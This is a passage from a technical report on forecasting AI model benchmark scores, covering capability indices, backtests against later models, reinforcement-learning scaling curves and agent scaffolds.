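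Those results come from ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large weights. With methods based on decision trees, the single index predicted better than the factors, although the tree methods were less accurate overall on these benchmarks. The preregistered plan didn't specify which method to use for the final comparison, and using three factors departed from it. Using two, four or five factors gave the same result under the linear method, which makes the departure less worrying. But all the models came from one snapshot of the leaderboard, so the test doesn't show that several factors predict later models' scores better than a single index does.

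Kearns examined construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. He analysed 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and models' scores on that factor tracked their parameter counts fairly closely. After Kearns adjusted the task scores for model size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Model size therefore accounts for part of what looks like general ability, but much of the correlation remains.

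Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets model size influence several capabilities and allows for measurement error in the scores. He held out one task at a time, fitted the relation between capabilities and that task to the lowest 80% of scores, and predicted the highest 20%. The table gives the average squared error of these predictions in logits.

| Basis for prediction | Average squared error |
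|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.56 |
| Five principal components | 1.47 |
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |

Both sets of capabilities predicted much better than size alone. The difference in accuracy between the two sets was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task, on which all three methods did badly. Kearns's model may describe the abilities more sensibly, but these results give a forecaster little reason to switch to it.

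### When one number is enough

One capability score is usually enough if the target is broad. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the ECI to measure how outdated the models in academic studies were. The median paper tested models about 10 points below the best available at the time, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Even if the ECI misplaced a few specialised models, the median over more than 12,000 papers would hardly change.

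A single index can also predict a more specific target if that target draws on many of the same skills. Ho and colleagues used theirs to predict time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people. They fitted the relation to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

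A single capability score is often the best a forecaster can do for a planned model. If the forecaster knows nothing about the developer or its plans, assuming the model will have average strengths in each speciality is more sensible than extrapolating capability components that barely correlate with compute.

The index predicts scores less accurately when a developer's models are consistently stronger in one area. Ho and colleagues found that it predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the software advantage has lasted through most generations of Claude. The gap in mathematics may be closing, as the mathematics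 scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general index.

Epoch AI measures these gaps with separate indices for software, mathematics and cybersecurity. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, the software and mathematics indices keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimate each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160.

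A forecaster can use past gaps to correct a general forecast. Suppose a developer's next model has a forecast index of 155, and the developer's recent models have been about 3 points higher in software than in general. On a programming benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the correction raises the forecast score from 62% to 69%. This assumes the developer will keep the same priorities, which it may not, as the narrowing of Claude's gap in mathematics shows.

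Epoch AI scales the field indices to the same overall pace by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in each. The indices therefore can't be used to tell whether mathematics is improving faster than software, and a gap between another model's field indices is relative to those two models. If GPT-5 is unusually good at mathematics, its mathematics index will still be 150.

The case for using several components is stronger when the model already exists and has scores on many benchmarks, particularly if the target depends on a skill that some of those benchmarks measure. The forecaster can check whether they help by hiding the target scores of the newest models, predicting them with one number and then with several, and comparing the errors. If there are only a few models to fit, the extra weights may capture noise, as the large weight on a pronoun test did in the subtraction formula.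 In that case, a single index with a wider forecast range is safer.

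## How forecasts fared against models released later

Most of the forecast errors reported so far come from backtests, where the models' scores were already available to the forecaster. A few forecasts were on record before the models came out. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast agent scores for January 2026. Epoch AI's trend line for its capability index, fitted to data from 1 September 2026, runs to the end of that year. These forecasts needed very different amounts of information about the new models, and a success is more impressive when the forecast needed less.

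### The formulas published in May 2024

Ruan and colleagues tested their fixed formulas on 20 base models from eight families, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and DeepSeek V2. The largest, Llama-3.1-405B, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 450 times the most used for any model in the standard fit.

The formulas take a model's own benchmark scores as inputs, so this test shows whether the relation between standard benchmarks and other tasks held for new models. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted Llama-3.1-405B's scores from its training plan.

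The relation mostly held for the new models. The curves accurately predicted their scores, including Llama-3.1-405B's, on unscrambling words, Persian questions, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Forecasts for GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting were reasonable. The clearest miss was on GSM8K when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Those forecasts, which Ruan and colleagues call "a bit off", still followed the general trend and were more accurate than forecasts from compute.

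One possible reason is that strong models are on a steeper part of the curve with direct answers than with chain of thought, so the same error in the underlying relation changes the predicted score more. For a Llama 2 model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the formulas predict 40% with direct answers and 93% with chain of thought. An error of half a logit either way gives 29–52% for direct answers but only 89–96% for chain of thought.

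This also means some of the successes were easy. Many older models could already do the arithmetic almost perfectly, so by May 2024 a forecaster without a formula could have guessed that a new flagship model would get nearly every subtraction right. The Persian and direct-answer results are more informative because they left more room for error.

Beating forecasts based on compute isn't a very demanding test, since compute predicts scores poorly across model families. A harder test would be to beat a forecast that reuses the score of the existing model with the most similar benchmark results. Several of the new families were direct successors of ones in the original data, such as Llama 3.1 after Llama 3 and Qwen2 after Qwen1.5, so slightly adjusting the predecessor's score might have worked well.

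The published formulas also stop being useful once models get perfect scores on every input benchmark. The inputs can't exceed 100%, so each formula predicts the same value for all such models.

| Target | Forecast for a model with perfect input scores |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 99% |
| Unscrambling words | 92% |
| Persian questions | 91% |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 74% |
| AgentBench | 62% |
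| AgentBoard | 59% |

The AgentBench formula would predict about 62% even for a model far better than any that existed in 2024. As models approach the top of the standard benchmarks, the formulas predict nearly the same score for all of them, and a forecaster has to refit the formulas using harder benchmarks as inputs. The 20 later models were all base models, so they didn't test the two agent formulas, which are for instruction-tuned models.

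Ruan and colleagues also fitted new curves to three harder benchmarks: GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard. These curves extrapolated reasonably well to larger models and predicted their scores better than compute did. But this was a backtest, not a preregistered forecast, and they chose the benchmarks after seeing how existing models scored. They left out IFEval and MuSR because open models did too poorly on them, and MMLU-Pro because it was too easy to predict from MMLU-like tests.

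### The backtest on 38 models

The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues covers more methods and, unlike the test of the fixed formulas, includes forecasts that need no results from the new model. In the first of its two parts, they measured how well a single known quantity predicts a model's score on each of the six benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard. The errors cover all the models in each test period, not only the best.

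| Known quantity | RMSE |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Elo rating | 0.080 |
| Training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

PC-1 and Elo have an advantage here because they come from tests of the finished model, while compute and release date can be known, or at least guessed, before then.

Release date is the worst of the four predictors because developers release strong and weak models on the same day. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano all came out on 7 August 2025, but Epoch AI gives them index values of 150.0, 145.9 and 141.1. A forecast that uses only the date must predict the same score for all three.

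The second part tests complete forecasts, starting from either compute or release date. Some predict the benchmark score directly, while others first predict PC-1 or Elo with a straight line, as described earlier. This time the errors cover only frontier models.

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute (RMSE) | From release date (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
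| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Forecasts that started from the release date and went through PC-1 had the smallest typical error, about 8 points, while those that started from compute and went through Elo had the largest, about 20 points. All four straight lines in the two-step methods fitted the existing frontier models well, with an R² of at least 0.91, so a good fit to those models did not guarantee a good forecast for later ones.

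### Why release date beat compute

Release date gave better forecasts than compute only when used with an intermediate measure of capability. Without that measure, it did slightly worse, with an RMSE of 0.125 against 0.119 for compute, and among all models it did much worse.

Much of the explanation is probably that a line fitted to release dates captures both growth in compute and improvements in data and training methods. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months. A line fitted to compute tends to underestimate later models because it leaves out the improvements that let them get more capability from the same amount of compute.

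Forecasting from the release date works only for leading models. The developer of a small, cheap model can choose to be two years behind the frontier, but a developer who wants to stay at the frontier can't. This is why the release date predicts scores so poorly when the test includes every model.

The intermediate step probably helps because its sigmoid can be fitted to all the available models, while a direct curve from date to benchmark score can be fitted only to the few frontier models.

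The two columns of the table don't cover the same models. Pimpale and colleagues counted a model as on the frontier by date if no earlier model had scored higher, and on the frontier by compute if no model trained with less compute had scored higher. A small model that does unusually well for its size is on the compute frontier, but not the date frontier, if a much larger model beat it the year before. The gap between 0.082 and 0.105 therefore can't be attributed entirely to the choice of input, because the forecasting problems also differed.

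The tests also covered short periods, some only two months long. This suits a method that assumes a constant pace of progress, because the pace has little time to change. A date also doesn't help a forecaster predict what would happen if a developer doubled its budget, since the date would stay the same.

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date, then benchmark scores from Elo. They used this method because release dates and Elo ratings were public for closed models, while compute usually wasn't. It had ranked second in the backtest, with an error of 0.095.

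### The forecasts for January 2026

These forecasts were for AI agents, whose scores depend on both the model and the software around it, called a scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues used the same simple scaffold to test 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The scaffold gave the model a command line, a Python session and a file editor, and limited it to 50 messages and 2 million tokens.

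Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. Better scaffolds had separate prompts for finding a bug and writing tests, and they let the model retry. Because scores depended so much on the scaffold, Pimpale and colleagues made one forecast for simple agents and another for the best agents. For RE-Bench, they used eight models' results from the evaluation organisation METR, which had spent little effort on improving the agents.

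| Benchmark | Simple agents, January 2026 | Best agents, January 2026 | Best agents reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% around March 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% around December 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0 around December 2026 (simple agents) |

The SWE-bench Verified forecast for the best agents was good. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, among the highest results published before the forecast date. The forecast was about 6 points too high, or 4 using the 85% that Pimpale and colleagues give elsewhere in the same paper. Both errors are smaller than the method's typical error in the backtest. A forecast of no improvement on the earlier best score of 62.2% would have been almost 19 points too low.

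The forecast for simple agents did much worse. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 74% on the SWE-bench leaderboard for a minimal agent with only a command line, 20 points above the forecast. That agent isn't identical to the one Pimpale and colleagues built, so the exact size of the miss is uncertain, but the difference seems unlikely to explain all of it. The forecast was still closer than assuming no progress, which would have predicted 33%.

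The two errors suggest that the forecasts overestimated how much elaborate scaffolds would help. They implied a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate agents in January 2026, but the two results above are only 7 points apart. In early 2025, elaborate scaffolds made up for a lot that models couldn't do by themselves. Later models, trained to reason at length, needed less of this help. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make all their forecasts too low. The forecast for simple agents was too low, but the forecast for the best agents was too high.

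The best published results at the end of 2025 were well short of 90%. This is consistent with the central forecast that models would reach 90% in March 2026, but it is not a strong test because the forecast's 95% interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027.

The date when agents reach 90% also depends on the benchmark's ceiling, which Pimpale and colleagues set at 100%. Some of the tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions. If this limited scores to 95%, going from 81% to 90% would require a gain of 1.14 logits instead of 0.75, which would take about 50% longer at a steady rate of improvement in logits.

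The other two forecasts, for Cybench and RE-Bench, are harder to score fairly. The Cybench forecast was for agents with one attempt at each task, so a result from an agent with ten attempts is weak evidence of its accuracy. A developer's own set-up may also be better than the public agents used for the fit. For RE-Bench, the 95% interval for reaching a score of 1, the level of the human experts, ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any plausible outcome would be consistent with it.

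All the date forecasts had a longer tail on the late side. This makes sense for a method that divides the remaining distance by an uncertain rate of progress. If the target is 10 points away and the central rate is 10 points a year, the central forecast is one year. A rate of 5 points a year moves the date a full year later, while a rate of 15 moves it only four months earlier.

### Extending the capability index to November 2026

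Forecasting a general index avoids having to choose a benchmark that may soon be out of date. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that had the highest Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when they came out, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line rises 14 points a year, the rate given in the first section. The fit uses data up to 1 September 2026, and it predicts an ECI of 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1.

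On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. They said this was above the trend for reasoning models that preceded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The September line was 6 points too low.

A six-point miss is substantial. At 14 points a year, the line wouldn't reach 174 until about April 2027, five months after the model came out. On a hard benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1, the model would score 60% instead of the forecast 45%. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain at the index's launch also corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete.

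Still, 174 is at the edge of the 90% interval, not far outside it. The interval is almost 10 points wide, or about eight months of progress. Epoch AI built it for the next frontier model, and it includes both the uncertainty of the line and the scatter of individual models around it. Each leading model has a 5% chance of reaching the top of its interval, but if three independent ones come out within a few months, the chance that at least one does is about 14%.

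One model well above a trend is weak evidence that the trend has changed, and other models that autumn were close to the line. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an index of 166, about where the line was in September. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, when the line was at 167.

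#### The outcome can change after the forecast

Epoch AI re-estimates all index values together whenever it adds new results, so a model's value can change even if nobody has tested it again. In the data that Epoch AI used for an earlier analysis of the trend up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had an index of 154.0 and GPT-5.2 had 152.0. By September 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had 153.1 and GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead with 153.3. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 164 in Lee's article to 166 in the October newsletter.

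These shifts are small compared with a 6-point miss, but they would matter for a forecast of which developer leads. A larger change came just before the result for Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new Bayesian method for calculating the index, published on 4 November 2026. The September line used the older method, and the two methods may space scores differently at the top of the scale. That could explain part of the 6-point miss, so a strict test would recalculate the line with the new method, using only models available in September.

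A forecast of the index should therefore specify when to read the result and which version of the method to use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the index on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Neither met the standard the organisation expects of its employees, so even an exact forecast of 174 would not have shown whether the model could do those jobs.

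### How much a trend adds to the last record

The simplest rule for forecasting the frontier is to assume that the last record will stand. A slightly better rule adds progress at the recent rate to that record. The table compares these rules with the September line for 11–12 November 2026, when the record was 174.

| Forecast | Data up to | Forecast index | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last record (Gemini 3 Pro) | December 2025 | 154.0 | +20.0 |
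| Last record plus 15.5 points a year | December 2025 | 169.2 | +4.8 |
| Last record (Claude Fable 5) | September 2026 | 162.5 | +11.5 |
| Epoch AI's line for reasoning models | September 2026 | 168.0 | +6.0 |

The slope of 15.5 points a year comes from Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which gave a 90% range of 13 to 18. With slopes at the ends of that range, the forecast from December 2025 would be about 167 to 172. The forecast was slightly closer than the September line even though it was based on data nine months older. That is probably luck, since both slopes are plausible for the same data and the next record could as easily have been 168.

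Both trends did much better than assuming no change. A fairer test needs more than one outcome, and Epoch AI's data allow a small test with four. Nine reasoning models set records by the end of 2025, and another four did so between February and June 2026. A straight line through the first nine rises by 13.1 points a year. The next table compares how well this line and the last record predict the other four. In the right-hand column, the forecaster updates both after every new record.

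| Rule | RMSE, fixed at the end of 2025 | RMSE, updated after each record |
|---|---|---|
| Last record stands | 5.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Straight line in release date | 1.8 points | 1.4 points |

Over about half a year, the line is far better than repeating the last record. For the next record, which was usually only a month or two away, it is only slightly better. Adding 2.3 points, the average size of the earlier steps, to the last record matches that small advantage, with an error of about 1 point. But this rule works only for a model already known to set a record, and it doesn't predict when the record will come.

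The calculation covers only four models, leaves out every model that failed to set a record, and uses index values from September 2026 instead of those available to a forecaster in December 2025. Still, it suggests that short-range tests can make a trend look more useful than it is. None of the six methods that Pimpale and colleagues backtested uses the last best score as the forecast, and some of their test periods lasted only two months. An average error of 8 points may be good or bad, depending on how much the best scores rose in those periods.

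The rate of progress can also change. In Epoch AI's earlier analysis, the best fit to the data from late 2021 to December 2025 had two lines, with the index rising by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. A forecaster who extended the slower rate from GPT-4 Turbo's index of 127.3 in April 2024 would have predicted 141 for November 2025, 13 points below the 154 that Gemini 3 Pro reached. A forecast of no progress would have been twice as far off.

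The acceleration would have been hard to notice as it happened. Even with data up to December 2025, the 90% interval for its date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also resampled the frontier models and found that two lines fit better than one in 80–90% of resamples, depending on the statistical criterion. This is decent evidence of an acceleration, but it came more than a year too late for forecasters in mid-2024 to use.

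### What a stronger test would need

In the test where the formulas were most strictly fixed in advance, the forecasts used the new models' own benchmark scores as inputs. The forecasts that needed only a date covered a handful of outcomes, which aren't independent. If one leading model is better than expected, it will probably beat the forecasts on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and the ECI at the same time. Three accurate forecasts for a single model would therefore be weaker evidence than three for models from different years.

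None of these tests uses a frontier model's planned compute to predict its benchmark scores before release. An outsider would need a reliable compute estimate to do this, and developers rarely publish one. A developer could do it privately, but the result would be convincing only if the developer published failed forecasts along with successful ones.

The forecasts also cover short periods. The longest one with a result here, for January 2026, was made less than a year in advance. Much better reasoning models arrived in that period, which made it a harder test than a quiet year. But its result is little evidence of how accurate forecasts two or three years ahead would be, because a small error in the yearly rate grows over time. If the ECI rises 18 points a year instead of the predicted 14, a forecast is 4 points too low after one year and 12 after three.

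A forecaster could make the next comparison more useful with little effort by publishing the best score so far next to each forecast, along with the date, benchmark version and agent set-up. For SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts of 87% and 54% would have appeared next to best scores of 62% and 33%, respectively. Anyone could then have checked in January 2026 whether the method was more accurate than assuming no progress, and whether its two forecasts had missed in the same direction.

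## Reasoning training and extra compute at answer time

A curve of scores against pretraining compute gives the same forecast for every model built on the same base model. From late 2024, such forecasts were often far too low for frontier models. Developers had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, and these models scored far above others with the same pretraining. Forecasters' compute figures usually leave out this extra training, and they never include the compute a model uses to answer a question.

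### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base model, 25 days later. Epoch AI gives V3 an ECI of 133.1 and R1 an ECI of 139.7, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 135 and a slope of 0.1, that difference would raise the expected score from 45% to 62%.

Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for both V3 and R1. Epoch AI estimates that later training brought the total to 3.4 × 10²⁴ for V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1, 18% more than V3. The Llama 2 family gained 15.2 index points from ten times the compute. At that rate, 18% more compute would add only 1.1 points, but R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3.

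The other 5.5 points could come from reinforcement learning raising scores more per operation than pretraining does, from R1 writing longer answers, or from both. The two index values aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A tester could learn more by limiting R1's reasoning to the length of V3's answers and measuring how much of R1's lead remained.

Post-training other than reasoning training also matters. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 has an index of 137.1, 4 points above the original, though Epoch AI lists the same training compute for both.

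Other pairs of ordinary and reasoning models show how much the gain varies.

| Ordinary version | ECI | Reasoning version | ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | +6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 137.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 142.0 | +4.9 |
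| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | +5.7 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 146.1 | +5.5 |

A forecaster who knows only that a developer plans a reasoning version of a model could add about 5 points to the forecast for the ordinary version. That would have been roughly right for four of these pairs and about 4 points too high for Gemini, although the interval for Gemini 2.0 Flash is more than 12 points wide. The correction needs updating as developers change how they train both kinds of model.

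### Why the two frontier trends don't isolate a cause

The frontier has risen by 14 index points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Extending the slower trend from February 2025 would have given about 144 for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5. A forecaster needed to notice the change, but the difference between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training.

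The non-reasoning trend runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the reasoning trend runs from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5. They overlap for less than six months, so the difference in slope also reflects changes in spending, data and other training methods.

Progress among non-reasoning models had already sped up. Their record rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months to April 2024, then by 10 points in the next 10 and a half months. A line through the eight non-reasoning records from April 2024 onwards rises by about 11 points a year, much closer to 14 than to 6.

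Choosing a starting point after seeing the data tends to exaggerate a change. But Epoch AI also dated the acceleration described in the previous section to April 2024, and even the latest plausible date for the acceleration is before the first reasoning models.

The timing is less clear for METR's time horizons. Epoch AI dates their acceleration to October 2024, just after the first reasoning models came out. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates it to February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend.

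Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. But the analysis had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

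The DeepSeek pair is therefore better evidence that post-training can raise scores without changes to pretraining, but the frontier trends are more useful for forecasting the next record score.

### Adding reinforcement learning to the compute total

The simplest fix is to add reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute. During this training, the model writes many answers to each problem, a program or another model grades them, and the better answers are made more likely. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about six, so the total is roughly eight operations per parameter for each token used in training.

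Developers rarely publish the number of tokens, so outsiders have to guess. Epoch AI assumes reinforcement learning for Grok 4 took 10% to 100% as much compute as its pretraining. For Kimi K2 Thinking, it assumes the additional post-training took 1% to 100% as much compute as was already used for Kimi K2.

These ranges leave total training compute uncertain by at most a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty in many compute estimates. But reinforcement learning compute is uncertain by a factor of 10 for Grok 4 and 100 for Kimi K2 Thinking. This matters because the DeepSeek example suggests that forecasters can't treat the two kinds of compute as interchangeable.

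A scaling curve also depends on the unit of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) measures compute in GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. In its standard set-up, 64 of the 80 chips only generated answers and the other 16 trained the model. A more efficient program for generating answers would reduce the GPU-hours without changing the number of operations, so a curve fitted in one unit doesn't apply to the other.

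### A separate curve for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues fit a sigmoid to the score during reinforcement learning:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is reinforcement learning compute only. $R_0$ is the score before this training, and $A$ is the asymptote, the score the run would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness of the curve. The curve has the same S-shape as the earlier ones when plotted against the logarithm of compute, with $R_0$ as the floor and $A$ as the ceiling.

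The law was tested on two large runs. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, it was fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000. Both runs closely followed the forecast.

The estimated asymptote depended heavily on the choice of curve. On the 8-billion-parameter run, the sigmoid gave 64.5%, close to where the scores levelled off, while a power law fitted to the same data gave 100%. Leaving out more of the early data lowered the power law's estimate to 74% but didn't change the sigmoid's. Across three repeated runs of a smaller experiment, the sigmoid's asymptote varied by at most 1.5 points either way.

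However, predicting the score after doubling the compute is a fairly easy test if the run is already levelling off. Suppose a run starts at 30%, has an asymptote of 65% and reaches the halfway point at 4,000 GPU-hours, with $B = 1$. Its score rises from 62.4% at 50,000 GPU-hours to 63.7% at 100,000, so a forecast of no change would be off by little more than a percentage point. Predicting the plateau from the steep part of the curve would be a much harder test.

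The asymptote also depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the asymptote from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers during training slowed early progress but also raised the asymptote. So even an outsider who knows the base model and the amount of reinforcement learning can't confidently forecast scores from another developer's curve.

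Khatri and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training set, not on a benchmark. AIME 2024 results generally improved as held-out accuracy rose, but in runs with small batches, benchmark scores stalled while held-out accuracy kept rising. A forecaster would need a second curve to convert held-out accuracy into benchmark scores, as in the two-step method for pretraining.

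### Tests of these laws in 2026

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts directly on benchmarks in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B in two runs, one on mathematics and the other on mathematics and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute. They compared the sigmoid with a simpler log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

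The log-linear and sigmoid curves were often almost identical over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while the mixed run levelled off and the sigmoid forecast was more accurate. A forecaster at step 200 had no good way to tell which curve would fit better. Forecasts for mathematics benchmarks were reliable in both runs, but forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable.

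More reinforcement learning on one subject doesn't guarantee higher scores in others. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. A curve of scores in one subject is therefore weak evidence about scores in another.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, argue that most runs are too short to determine the sigmoid's asymptote. This is the same problem as estimating a benchmark's ceiling from weak models. They used the log-linear law instead and let pretraining determine both its level and its slope:

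$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\left(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

$L$ is pretraining loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of reinforcement learning compute, so $f(L)$ is the expected score at that amount and $g$ is the gain from each further tenfold increase.

One scaling law was fitted to small models trained on chess games and then on chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more pretraining data improved faster. If this also holds for large language models, pretraining and reinforcement learning compute can't simply be added, because the value of one depends on the other.

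The law predicted the results of runs left out of the fit well when given their pretraining loss. It worked less well on easy puzzles, where strong models were already near the maximum score. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed a similar pattern across 14 checkpoints. Neither test involved a model near the frontier.

Other developers have used both log-linear and sigmoid curves. Microsoft AI (2026) describes log-linear gains over thousands of steps for its MAI-Thinking-1 model. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the sigmoid to theorem proving and finds that the asymptote varies by only 1.1% when half the data points are dropped at random. It still treats the fitted curve as a supplement to long runs, not a replacement.

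All these methods need scores from early in a run. They can help a developer decide whether to continue training, but they don't give an outsider a forecast for an unreleased model.

### Scores as a function of the answer budget

Even after training ends, a model's score can depend on how much it writes before answering. A forecaster can include this by adding the number of tokens per answer, $T_a$, to the usual line:

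$$\text{logit}(p) = \alpha + \beta\log_{10}C + \delta\log_{10}T_a$$

Suppose a model scores 40% with 2,000 tokens per answer and 50% with 8,000. Quadrupling the tokens then adds 0.41 logits. If that trend continues, the model will score 60% with 32,000 tokens. With the LLaMA slope of 1.55 logits per tenfold increase in pretraining compute, each fourfold increase in tokens would raise the score as much as using about 1.8 times the pretraining compute. These numbers are hypothetical, and a real curve would flatten once additional reasoning stopped helping.

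To fit $\delta$, a tester has to run the same model at several budgets and record how many tokens it used each time, including any reasoning hidden from the user. The ECI can't be used to fit $\delta$ because it uses each model's best result across settings.

Money is a better unit than tokens for comparing different models, since a token costs more to produce with a larger model. But prices change, so a forecast in dollars should state the date of its prices. It should also include the cost of failed attempts and tool use, which can be large for agents.

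### Agent tools and prompts

The agent software around a model can raise its benchmark score as much as a large increase in training compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent that Pimpale and colleagues built and 62.2% with the best public one, a difference of 1.2 logits. At the LLaMA slope, a developer would need about six times the pretraining compute for the same gain.

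The better agents often used more compute at answer time as well as better prompts and tools, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The simple agent made one attempt instead of choosing among several solutions. When its conversation filled the available space, the software deleted the oldest messages except the instructions.

The choice of agent also strongly affected the forecast dates. Pimpale and colleagues expected simple agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around January 2028, almost two years later than the best agents. On Cybench, the gap was about six months. They suggest that developers had put much less effort into improving agents for Cybench.

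The forecast for the best agents combined results from many set-ups. Its slope therefore includes improvements in agent software as well as in models, and the forecast can be wrong if either speeds up or slows down. The forecast for simple agents avoids this problem by using the same software throughout, but becomes less relevant if people stop using such agents.

### What a forecast has to specify

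A later score can test a forecast only if both refer to the same conditions. The forecaster should name the exact model version where possible, because models with the same name can differ. The June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, have index values of 130.0 and 134.3. For a model that doesn't exist yet, the forecaster should specify whether the forecast covers the developer's best model, its standard model or any model released by a certain date.

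A forecast should specify reasoning effort with a number as well as a label, because one developer's "high" setting may use several times as many tokens as another's, and an update can change what the label means. A limit on tokens or cost per question makes results easier to compare.

A forecast for an agent should specify the agent's tools, its instructions, and its limits on time, messages and tokens. It should also specify whether the agent has internet access, because the agent could find the benchmark's answers online.

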